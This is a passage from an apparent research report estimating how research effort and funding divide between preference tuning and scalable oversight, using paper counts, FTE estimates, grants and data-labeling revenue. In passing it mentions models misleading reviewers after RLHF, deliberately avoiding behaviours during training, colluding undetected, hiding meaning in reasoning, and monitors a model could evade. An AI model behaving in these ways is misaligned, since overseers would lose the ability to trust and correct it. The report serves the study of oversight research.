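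Most of them don't work at the leading AI companies either. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the total, since any paper involving two of these companies would be counted twice. Arb's figure of more than 500 FTEs for iterative alignment is mostly company staff, so the Tracker and the Shallow Review largely measure different groups of people.

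We can check this by dividing papers by FTEs. If tuning and oversight papers grew at the same rate as the rest of the Tracker's safety papers, about 149 of the 164 oversight papers have appeared since the start of 2024, or roughly 56 a year. Arb's narrow total for oversight was 8 to 40 FTEs, which implies 1.4 to 7 papers per FTE per year. Researchers would have to be very productive to reach the lower rate, and the higher one is hard to believe given how much work a conference paper takes. Either Arb's estimate leaves out many academics who work on oversight, or the Tracker counts as oversight some research that Arb would put in another category.

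The same calculation for preference tuning gives about 156 papers a year from at least 500 FTEs, or no more than 0.3 per FTE. We would expect a rate this low if most of the 500 work on products and rarely publish, and if the Tracker files many tuning papers under general capabilities.

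## Counting money

Grants are the most visible spending on scalable oversight, while most spending on preference tuning comes from companies that buy data to train their products. A rough comparison for 2024 puts spending on preference tuning at 8.5 to 102 times spending on scalable oversight. Nearly all the tuning money counted went into products, and the oversight total excludes any money AI companies spent on their own oversight researchers.

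### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. The foundation starred the eight areas it most wanted to fund and put a dagger on three where it would set a high bar for funding.

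Neither scalable oversight nor preference tuning was one of the 21 areas, but two areas dealt directly with oversight and others were closely related to it.

| Research area | Priority | Connection to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Control evaluations | Starred | Testing whether debate, AI critique and similar methods still work when some of the AI systems attempt sabotage |
| Reward hacking of human oversight | Unmarked | Studying how models exploit judges' mistakes, and finding ways to correct those mistakes |
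| Encoded reasoning | Starred | Looking for hidden meanings in written reasoning that people may rely on to supervise a model |
| Activation monitoring | Unmarked | Detecting bad behavior from a model's internal activity |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Could include an entirely new oversight method |

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the longer guide to the areas, gives example projects for each. Under reward hacking, it suggests using larger models and more realistic feedback to repeat the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught a model to mislead reviewers. It also suggests developing new methods that correct judges' mistakes and keep working when a model trains against them. This is the clearest request for a new oversight method in either area, and it appears under reward hacking, the unmarked area.

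Preference tuning did worse in the guide, which excludes projects that only show that a learned reward model can be exploited and gives low priority to studies of backdoors in which the attacker can only tamper with RLHF labels. The foundation reasoned that sufficiently capable AI systems could get around RLHF by deceiving the people who judge them. It worried that oversight protocols might eventually fail too, for instance if AI systems learned to collude undetected.

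If Open Philanthropy had divided the $40 million equally among the areas, each would have received $1.9 million, and the two oversight areas together $3.8 million. If each starred area had received twice as much as an unmarked one, and each unmarked area twice as much as one with a dagger, the two oversight areas together would have received $4.4 million. These sums only give a sense of scale, because the foundation didn't set a budget for each area and could have spent much more or less than $40 million. Open Philanthropy (2025) described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough.

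The foundation doesn't seem to have published how it divided the awards among the 21 areas. Someone could try to reconstruct this from its public grants database, but a short grant description often won't show whether a project on, say, monitoring coding agents is about oversight.

The stars are weak evidence of what the field needs. Researchers argued about what the call left out, and the foundation said it had favored areas its grant evaluators knew well.

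### Superalignment grants and the Alignment Project

OpenAI listed scalable oversight as a topic in an earlier program, the $10 million in Superalignment grants it announced in December 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The program offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students. Other topics included weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability, and OpenAI gave no budget for each topic.

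The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a larger program, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the program received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then the total had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get free computing power.

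OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* gives its contribution to this total as $7.5 million, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) gives the same contribution as £5.6 million. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic also back the Alignment Project, so adding its total to the funders' own giving will count some of the money twice.

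Scalable oversight was central to the thinking behind the program. A few months before the launch, Pfau (2025) explained the plan of AISI's alignment team in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. The team would write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a model trained with an oversight method such as debate. It would then list everything that had to be true for the argument to work and fund many attempts at each unsolved part.

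It is hard to say which grants are for oversight. A safety case built on debate needs a proof that debaters are honest once neither can gain by changing its strategy, and evidence that training has reached that point. A model might deliberately avoid trying some behaviors during training, so that training never reinforces them and appears to have leveled off. Pfau suggested that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how training settles on a solution, might help rule this out. The purpose of a grant for that work would be oversight, but its title might mention only the geometry of neural networks.

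UK AISI's categories don't separate the two fields either. Its *Our priority research areas* organizes the research agenda by academic discipline, to attract people from outside AI safety. Its *Learning Theory*, which covers one of those disciplines, has a single heading for "Scalable Oversight and Preference Learning". Most of the problems under that heading are about oversight, so a researcher working on a faster version of DPO would find little to apply for. One problem is whether a debate method could decline to judge dangerous questions and still limit the total harm from its mistakes. Another is how fast debaters can learn before training stops converging on honesty.

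UK AISI acknowledged that many of the agenda's alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate. It attributed this to what its teams and collaborators had worked on so far, and warned applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of priority. The three projects that AISI chose to illustrate the first awards are more varied:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
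- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the incentives and rules around AI systems.
- Physicists at Stanford are working on a training algorithm whose results are easier to predict.

Only one of the three projects, LawZero's, resembles scalable oversight. The three were picked to show variety, so we can't infer the proportion among all 60 from them, but AISI links to a full list of awardees that someone could sort by hand. If oversight projects received average grants, their share would be £4.5 million if there were 10 of them and £13.5 million if there were 30.

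AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026 but now says it is unlikely to run a similar program this year.

Smaller programs sometimes fund projects with "oversight" in the title. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies, runs an AI Safety Fund that gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round, an average of about $450,000 each. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a project called "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks", run by the Institute for Decentralized AI. The project's title could describe supervising work that people can't evaluate, or simply monitoring many AI agents.

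### Total giving and the grant to Resolution

Funders publish much better totals for AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, gives a higher 2025 figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving. That figure is the sum of public grants from two of the foundation's funds, which probably cover more than the foundation's own total does. Expected giving for 2026 across all the funders in the digest is about $1.8 billion, with some money counted more than once. None of these totals separates out scalable oversight.

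The news outlet Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, made a narrower estimate. Its article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for "technical alignment and oversight projects" at around $12 million, or 7% of the $168 million. Some of the difference must be fieldbuilding and security, and some may be technical work, such as evaluations, that Transformer left out. If Transformer's category includes all of Open Philanthropy's grants for scalable oversight, those grants came to at most about $12 million that year.

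A single grant has since far exceeded that figure. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who was the first author of the original debate paper and later AISI's chief scientist. It is the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant will fund researchers, AI systems that help with theoretical work, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs.

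Resolution describes its subject as "rigorous alignment research" in theory and experiment, and its announcement never mentions scalable oversight or divides the budget by topic. Irving's history is a reason to count all of the money as oversight, but even a quarter of the guaranteed amount would be $27 million, more than twice Transformer's figure for 2024. How one classifies Resolution could therefore affect an estimate for 2026 more than all the smaller grants combined.

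Other large grants raise the same problem. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is best known for its work on AI control. Some of that work tests oversight protocols against models that attempt sabotage, and some has little to do with supervising hard tasks.

### Funders named in papers

Acknowledgements in papers are another way to trace grants. The AI Safety Research Tracker searched the full text of safety papers and found Open Philanthropy credited in 120, or about 5%. The next most credited philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appeared in 10 and 8.

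This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy pays for more published safety research than any other foundation. The Tracker's data could also show what kinds of research it funds, since they are public and give a subdomain for each paper. If the foundation funded oversight at the same rate as other safety research, we would expect about 8 of the 120 papers to be on oversight. A much higher number would suggest that the foundation favors oversight.

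But a count of acknowledgments can't be converted into dollars. Authors thank a foundation in the same way for $5,000 of computing credits and for a $2 million grant. The foundation committed a total of $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Dividing that by 120 papers gives over $4 million per paper, far more than a conference paper costs. Most of the money evidently went to things other than conference papers, or to papers that don't mention the foundation. Some of it paid for work that researchers haven't published yet.

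Money that passes through an intermediary is particularly easy to miss. A foundation may fund a fellowship program that pays a student, and the student may thank only the program. The Tracker also covered only the first part of each acknowledgments section, so it will have missed some funders named later.

Acknowledgments reveal even less about funding for preference tuning, because a company that pays its own researchers doesn't usually appear as a funder. The Tracker's search also left out tuning papers that it hadn't classified as safety research.

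### What companies pay for preference tuning

The price of preference data is better known than the price of oversight research. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, estimates that one human preference judgment costs from about $1 to more than $10. A judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models describes a dataset of about 1.4 million human comparisons, which would have cost between $1.4 million and $14 million at Lambert's prices.

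In January 2025, Lambert also estimated that post-training cost Meta $10–20 million in total for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, which came out a year later and had a post-training team of about 200 people. So post-training for one model may have cost more than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its whole 2025 call.

Only part of that was preference tuning. Meta used a reward model and DPO for Llama 3.1, but it also put a lot of work into sample answers for programming, mathematics and the use of software tools. Preference tuning's share was plausibly a quarter to a half, or at least $12.5–25 million. The share has probably fallen since, because developers now do much more training on tasks that a computer can check. In July 2025, for example, xAI reported using about as much computing power for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its initial training, and emphasized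 verifiable tasks. A large post-training budget in 2026 may therefore include fairly little preference tuning.

Most of Meta's spending also went to production rather than research. Buying a million comparisons to improve a chatbot is production, while testing whether 100,000 well-chosen ones would work as well is research and might cost a small fraction as much. Meta's reports describe both kinds of work but don't give separate costs.

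The revenue of data-labeling firms, which hire people to judge and write training data, gives a view of the whole market. According to press reports, Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI had about $870 million. Neither firm has published a breakdown, but a reasonable guess is that preference tuning accounts for between 10% and 40% of the total. Both firms also sell sample answers, test questions and attempts to make models misbehave, and Scale AI has customers in government and self-driving cars.

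Mercor, a firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, reached annualized revenue of about $500 million in 2025. Some of its experts write scoring rubrics, which count as preference tuning under the technique rule. Since 2024, other spending has moved to simulated workplaces in which software checks whether an AI agent has finished its task. That spending belongs to neither field. The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

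### A comparison for 2024

The comparison uses 2024 because it is the only year with figures for both the labeling firms and Open Philanthropy's alignment grants. The tuning estimate is 10–40% of the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which is the share assumed to come from preference judgments. The oversight estimate is based on Transformer's figure of $12 million for Open Philanthropy's grants plus OpenAI's $10 million in Superalignment grants, all of which is assumed to have reached grantees in 2024. Up to 100% of that $22 million could have gone to scalable oversight. The low estimate uses a third because scalable oversight was one of several topics in both programs.

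| | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI | $1.87 billion | $1.87 billion |
| Share for preference judgments | 10% | 40% |
| **Preference tuning** | **$187 million** | **$748 million** |
| Alignment and oversight grants | $22 million | $22 million |
| Share for scalable oversight | 100% | 33% |
| **Scalable oversight** | **$22 million** | **$7.3 million** |
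| **Tuning-to-oversight ratio** | **8.5** | **102** |

The range includes the whole range from Arb's counts of researchers, 12.5 to 62.5, but this is not confirmation, because the two shares are guesses and different guesses would have given a different range.

The comparison also mixes different kinds of spending. The labeling firms' revenue is an operating cost for AI companies, which need new data for each model whether or not they learn anything from collecting it, while the grants mostly pay people to do research. If we assume that companies bought 5% of the preference data for research and the rest for products, the tuning side falls to $9–37 million and the ratio to between 0.4 and 5. This ratio underestimates the research gap because it includes the grantees' salaries on the oversight side but no researchers' salaries on the tuning side.

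Those missing salaries are large. If each of the 500 or more people in Arb's iterative alignment category cost a company $500,000 a year, the total would be at least $250 million. At the same rate, Arb's 8–40 oversight researchers would cost $4–20 million. But because both estimates use the same salary, their ratio is just the ratio of the headcounts, so they add no evidence about the gap.

Computing power used inside companies is also missing, and nobody outside them can price it. This omission could be especially serious for oversight. The computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team would almost certainly have been worth many times the $10 million it offered in grants, although the team apparently received much less than promised. OpenAI says it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to "scalable methods", but grant records include none of that work.

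Timing is a smaller problem. Revenue covers one year, while a funder may announce a grant in one year and pay it out over three. This will matter more for 2026, when several of Coefficient Giving's largest grants run for two or three years.

The ratio of spending on preference data to spending on oversight may have fallen considerably since 2024. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding are on track to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024. If oversight kept its share, the $12 million in Transformer's estimate would become about $72 million, and companies would have to spend six times as much on preference data to keep the ratio the same. That seems unlikely, because so much of their new spending is going to tasks that software can check.

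## How far measurement errors could move the ratio

The estimates so far put the tuning-to-oversight ratio between 0.4 and 102. Much of that spread comes from counting different things, such as researchers, papers and dollars. But any single count can also be wrong, because somebody put papers in the wrong field or companies did work they never published. Some fairly large errors hardly change the ratio, while an error of 5% could cut the highest researcher-based estimate by three quarters.

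### Papers in the wrong field

Suppose a count labels $O$ papers as oversight and $T$ papers as tuning. A fraction $a$ of the papers labeled oversight are really about tuning, and a fraction $b$ of those labeled tuning are really about oversight. The true number of oversight papers is then $O(1-a) + Tb$, and the true ratio is

$$R_{\text{true}} = \frac{T(1-b) + Oa}{O(1-a) + Tb}.$$

The AI Safety Research Tracker's count of conference papers has $O = 164$ and $T = 457$, a ratio of 2.8. If a fifth of its oversight labels and a tenth of its tuning labels are wrong, correcting them moves 33 papers from oversight to tuning and 46 from tuning to oversight. The new totals are $O = 177$ and $T = 444$. The ratio falls only to 2.5 because the two errors mostly cancel.

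The errors wouldn't cancel if they all went one way. The ratio would be 3.7 with only the first error and 2.0 with only the second. Errors among the tuning papers matter more because there are more tuning papers. Each percentage point of error moves 4.6 tuning papers, compared with 1.6 oversight papers.

If $a = 0$, the two fields would be equal in size only if $b$ were about 0.32, meaning that 147 of the 457 papers counted as tuning would really be about oversight. Among the ten papers classified earlier, switching from the technique rule to the problem rule moved three of the eight tuning papers (38%) to oversight. But that list had a far higher share of hard cases than the literature does, so an error of 32% is unlikely.

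Mislabeled tuning work distorts large ratios more than small ones. As the measured ratio grows, the corrected one approaches $(1-b)/b$, where $b$ is the share of tuning labels that are wrong. If that share is 10%, the true ratio can't be much above 9. Arb Research's figures of 500 FTEs in iterative alignment and 8–40 in the narrow definition of oversight give a ratio of 12.5 to 62.5. If 5% of the 500 actually work on oversight, the oversight total becomes 33–65 and the ratio falls to between 7.3 and 14.4.

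Nobody has published values of $a$ or $b$ for any of these counts, but they wouldn't be hard to estimate. To estimate $b$, someone could read 100 randomly chosen tuning papers from the Tracker. If 10 were about oversight, the 95% confidence interval for $b$ would run from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With $a$ at 0.2, the ratio would be between 1.9 and 3.0.

The formula corrects only for papers from one field that were counted in the other, so it doesn't account for papers that belong to neither. If a quarter of the 457 papers were about something else, such as removing dangerous knowledge from models, the ratio would be 2.1.

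### Work that companies don't publish

We can't count unpublished work, but we can calculate how much of it there would have to be to change the result. Let $h_T$ be the share of tuning work that stays unpublished and $h_O$ the share of oversight work. Then

$$R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{published}} \times \frac{1-h_O}{1-h_T}.$$

If the same share of tuning and oversight work is unpublished, counting the missing papers leaves the Tracker's ratio the same, even if researchers publish almost nothing. If half of all tuning work is unpublished and all oversight work is published, counting the 457 missing tuning papers doubles the ratio to 5.6. Halving the ratio to 1.4 would take only 164 missing oversight papers, if no tuning papers were missing.

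It is harder to believe that there are 164 unpublished oversight papers than 457 unpublished tuning papers, even though 164 is the smaller number. The 457 papers would be less than one for each of the 500 or more FTEs in iterative alignment. With only 8–40 FTEs in oversight, each would need at least four unpublished papers in addition to everything they have published, and some of those people work at universities and government institutes that have little reason for secrecy. Companies also have stronger commercial reasons to hide tuning methods than oversight methods.

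Companies have at least one good reason to hide oversight work, because a detailed paper on how a company monitors its AI agents could help a model evade the monitor. Even so, unpublished work very probably makes the true ratio of tuning to oversight higher than the published one. But unpublished tuning work would have to be extremely common to explain the whole difference between the ratios for papers and FTEs. To raise the Tracker's ratio to 12.5, 78% of tuning work would have to be unpublished if all oversight work were published, and 89% if only half of oversight work were published.

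Anthropic has released a figure that limits how much hidden oversight work it could be doing, measured by computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, safety research used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. The oversight work that Anthropic classifies as safety research therefore used at most about 6%. If oversight used all of that, a ratio of 12.5 would require tuning to use 75% of the total, which is hard to believe. If oversight used 1%, tuning would need only 12.5%.

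The 6% figure excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, which could easily include a critic model such as CriticGPT. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so safety's share of total effort may be higher than 6%.

### Outputs and people in the same review

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists papers and posts, which it calls outputs, and also estimates FTEs, so we can compare two measures from the same source. The review lists 18 outputs for iterative alignment: 2 during pretraining and 16 afterwards. It also lists 18 for oversight, counting one paper twice: 6 for debate, 4 for weak-to-strong generalization and 8 for supervising AIs that improve AIs. The ratio of outputs is therefore about 1.

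The FTE estimates for the same groups are very different. Iterative alignment has more than 500, while weak-to-strong generalization and AI supervision have 3–30 combined. Debate has no estimate, but even if we assume 10 FTEs for it, the ratio is at least 12.5.

The number of outputs listed for a field is the number of people in it, times the outputs each person produces, times the share of those outputs that makes the list. If $p$ is outputs per person and $l$ is the share listed, then

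$$R_{\text{outputs}} = R_{\text{FTE}} \times \frac{p_T}{p_O} \times \frac{l_T}{l_O}.$$

An FTE ratio of 12.5 would become an output ratio of 1 only if the last two factors multiplied to 0.08. That would happen if oversight researchers each produced about 3.5 times as many outputs as preference-tuning researchers, and Arb listed about 3.5 times as large a share of the oversight outputs.

Both are plausible, since post-training teams probably publish little per person and Arb's search favored work that its authors describe as safety research. According to its *Methodology* page, Arb collected arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. A paper on a faster version of DPO could easily meet none of these criteria. Arb also warns that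 the language model it used as a first filter systematically left things out.

Counting forum posts also raises the total for oversight more than the total for tuning. The 18 oversight outputs include the transcript of a talk and a series of posts on debate by the UK AI Security Institute, with the series counted as one output. A field's total also depends on how finely Arb divides it. Each entry has a list headed "some outputs", usually with fewer than 20 items, so a field split into three entries can have more outputs listed than the same field in one.

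Some outputs could count as either oversight or preference tuning. Half of the 12 outputs under iterative alignment's subheading on using existing models to align further ones also appear in the three oversight lists. The ratio is 1.8 if all 12 count as tuning and 0.8 if they all count as oversight. Arb's entry on asymptotic guarantees, which is part of the narrow definition of oversight, also includes a theoretical paper on whether DPO, a preference-tuning method, can learn diverse human values.

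The FTE estimates are much rougher than the output counts, which anyone can check by recounting the lists. But the lists were not meant to be representative samples, so the equal counts of 18 are very weak evidence that the two fields receive similar effort.

### Research done by AI systems

A headcount measures research effort only if people do most of the research, which is becoming less true at the leading companies. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the measured work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

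IT之家 reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Claude examined how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were, on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. The result therefore depends on Claude's judgment of work that Claude helped to do. It also covers all AI research and development, without separate figures for tuning or oversight.

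If AI systems do a fraction $f$ of a field's work, the total is the people's work divided by $1-f$. At 26%, 100 researchers and their AI systems would do as much as 135 researchers alone. This is a simplification, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude contributes to work that people lead.

AI labor affects the ratio in the same way as unpublished work. If AI does a share $f_O$ of oversight research and $f_T$ of tuning research, the true ratio is the headcount ratio multiplied by $(1-f_O)/(1-f_T)$. The ratio therefore stays the same if AI does 26% of the work in both fields. If AI did 50% of oversight research and 26% of tuning research, the true ratio would be about a third lower than the headcount ratio. If those shares were swapped, it would be about 50% higher.

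Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that it is unclear whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams. They suggest safety research may be harder to accelerate because its progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. Anthropic's computing figures suggest that AI may help safety research at least as much as other research. Safety research received about 12% of the computing power for research and development done by AI, twice its share of the total.

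In one experiment, AI agents did oversight research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days on weak-to-strong generalization with small models and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%. The agents' combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Arb's lowest estimate for everyone working on weak-to-strong generalization is 2 FTEs, or about 4,000 hours a year. The agents logged about a fifth of that in five days. A headcount would leave out the agents.

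However, an agent's hour isn't worth the same as a researcher's. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement didn't carry over to production. The problem also suited agents unusually well, because a computer could score every attempt. In its technical report on the experiment, Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting. If that is right, a few people who write good evaluations could direct a large amount of oversight research, and the field could grow a lot without adding people.

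Counting the time agents spend running does not solve the problem. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, explains that the 3.1 measures only how long the agents run, not how many experiments succeed or how much researchers achieve. If we counted agent workdays as labor anyway, a tuning team with 3.1 agent workdays per person would look about twice as large as an oversight team with the same number of people but only one agent workday per person.

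OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Because people make these choices, a headcount may remain a reasonable measure of how much attention a company gives each field, even after it stops being a good measure of the work done.

### All the ratios in one table

The table gives the main estimates of the ratio. No source gives enough information to calculate one for computing power.

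| Unit and source | Date | Tuning compared with oversight | Ratio | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs, Arb | 2025 | Iterative alignment; three oversight entries | 12.5–62.5 | Too high: includes whole post-training teams |
| FTEs, Arb | 2025 | Iterative alignment; entries under "Make AI solve it" | 6.25–25 | Unclear: includes post-training teams, but also interpretability as oversight |
| FTEs, Arb | 2025 | Iterative alignment; narrow oversight, latent knowledge and chain-of-thought monitoring | 2.8–13 | Unclear: very broad on both sides |
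| Listed outputs, Arb | Dec 2024–Nov 2025 | Iterative alignment during and after pretraining; debate, weak-to-strong and AI supervision | 1 | Too low: search favors self-described safety research |
| Conference papers, Tracker | 2019–2026 | Alignment training; scalable oversight | 2.8 | Too low: misses tuning papers outside the safety class |
| Conference papers, Silva | 2020–2025 | Alignment training; scalable oversight | 3.5 | Too low, for the same reason |
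| Company papers, Delaney and colleagues | Jan 2022–July 2024 | The 31 papers on human feedback, if 5–10 are oversight | 2.1–5.2 | The split is a guess |
| Dollars, labeling revenue and grants | 2024 | All preference data; oversight grants | 8.5–102 | Too high: mostly data for products |
| Dollars, labeling revenue and grants | 2024 | 5% of preference data; oversight grants | 0.4–5 | Too low: leaves out salaries of tuning researchers |

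The highest ratios include a lot of product work under preference tuning, and most of the lowest leave out a lot of tuning research, so correcting these errors would bring the estimates closer together. The dates of the estimates matter less than their definitions, except that nearly all the figures for people and money are from before AI systems took over much of the work.

### A better measurement

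A better count would start with a published definition of each field. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wrote a definition for a related purpose, limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that companies can't get around by relabeling their work and that reasonable experts would apply the same way.

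Both requirements make sense for oversight and tuning, but some of Westover and Sheffield's other choices don't. When they are unsure whether work is capabilities research, they prefer to count it so that they don't miss any, and they treat activities that need little computing power as negligible. Much of scalable oversight is hard to classify or needs little computing power, so similar rules would make the field look smaller than it is.

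Two people should then classify the papers separately. At ten minutes a paper, reading the Tracker's 621 papers on tuning and oversight would take each of them about 100 hours. The percentage of papers on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who both call 10% of papers oversight would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

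$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Agreement on 90% of the papers can give a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low kappa would show that the definition needs work before anyone relies on the ratio.

Papers that fit both fields could count partly towards each. If paper $i$ gets an oversight weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

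For the ten papers classified earlier, one could set each paper's weight to the fraction of the three rules that classify it as oversight. CriticGPT would get 1/3 and MONA 2/3. The weights add up to 4 for oversight and 6 for tuning, so the ratio of tuning to oversight is 1.5. It would be better to publish the three rules' separate ratios of 4, 1 and 1, because a single number doesn't show how much the rules disagree.

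The coders should also look outside AI safety, where most of the missing tuning papers probably are. They could read 1,000 of the 53,466 papers the Tracker put in other classes. If 30 were about preference tuning and none about oversight, the estimate would be about 1,600 missing tuning papers, with a 95% range of roughly 1,100 to 2,300. The ratio would then be between about 10 and 17. Reading this sample would narrow the ratio's range far more than checking the existing labels.

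Papers can't show how companies divide their staff, so companies would have to report it. A useful survey would ask every research team, including post-training, how many full-time equivalents it spends on four things: tuning research, routine tuning of products, oversight research, and running monitors that are already in use. It would count fractions of people's time and list the work of AI agents separately. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track researchers' time, headcount, computing power and the share of research spending that goes to capital, because each measure can make up for weaknesses in the others. They add that companies could share commercially sensitive figures only with auditors or governments.

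Somebody would need to check the answers that companies and their staff give. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invites companies to "showcase" their practices to the experts who will grade them, which gives companies a reason to describe as much work as possible as safety research. Staff surveys can also be unreliable. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff use its models. It concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the survey, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Time sheets or project records would be more reliable than staff's impressions.

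Computing power may be easier to check than staff time. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators will monitor figures such as the 6% for safety research, and could ask how much of that goes to scalable oversight.

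Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that every frontier company regularly report how much computing power it uses for AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would check that the reported uses are accurate and that the company has no hidden computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how companies could do this, starting with a database of every job they run and the GPU-hours it used. Their example entries also show the type of work, the user, the model and the data.

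Lifland, Dean and Larsen want these reports mainly so that companies can slow AI development and prove it. Their categories don't separate preference tuning from oversight, but the job records could. Training a reward model for a chatbot might look the same at the hardware level as training one to judge debates, but knowing the user's team would often distinguish them.

Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capabilities research. But if the error is 6% of a company's total computing power, it could be larger than the amount the company uses for scalable oversight.

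## Whether the gap shows that oversight is neglected

Most of the estimates show preference tuning getting more research effort than scalable oversight, though they differ widely on how much more. A gap like this does not by itself show that the smaller field needs money. Still, in early 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called for a much bigger alignment effort partly on the basis of headcounts. It compared about 300 technical AI safety researchers with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, and about 7 researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team with a company of about 400.

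But a problem is neglected when it gets little effort relative to what it could productively use, and a headcount doesn't measure what a field could use. Getting from the gap to a grant takes a longer argument:

1. Preference tuning gets far more research effort than scalable oversight.
2. Companies pay for tuning because it makes their products better.
3. They have weaker reasons to pay for oversight.
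4. More oversight research would reduce the risks from AI.
5. So outside funders who want to reduce those risks should favor oversight.

Hardly anyone disputes that companies will pay for tuning. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who rated research areas by how much they might reduce existential risk, thought years ago that industry already had strong enough incentives to work on preference learning. The claims about oversight are much less certain.

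### What companies gain from each field

In their study of safety research at AI companies, Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. A company with a good reputation for safety can more easily attract staff and customers. Regulators may prohibit some outputs, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. Some safety techniques also make a product more useful.

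RLHF and AI feedback do well on all three. They make chatbots less likely to insult users or break the law and, above all, more likely to respond sensibly to users' requests. Debate and iterated amplification could do none of this for a product in 2024. Delaney and colleagues thought that techniques needing years of research would appeal less to corporate decision-makers, so they predicted that companies would concentrate on methods like RLHF.

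The analysis deliberately leaves out what the people running the companies care about. All three companies in the study were founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks, but Delaney and colleagues found it unclear how this would affect the choice of research, and they thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew. The omission matters because reputation, regulation and usefulness don't easily explain why OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team in 2023, though they better explain why the team apparently never got it.

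A funder also can't cite the study as evidence that oversight is neglected. It names three areas that companies seemed unlikely to take up:

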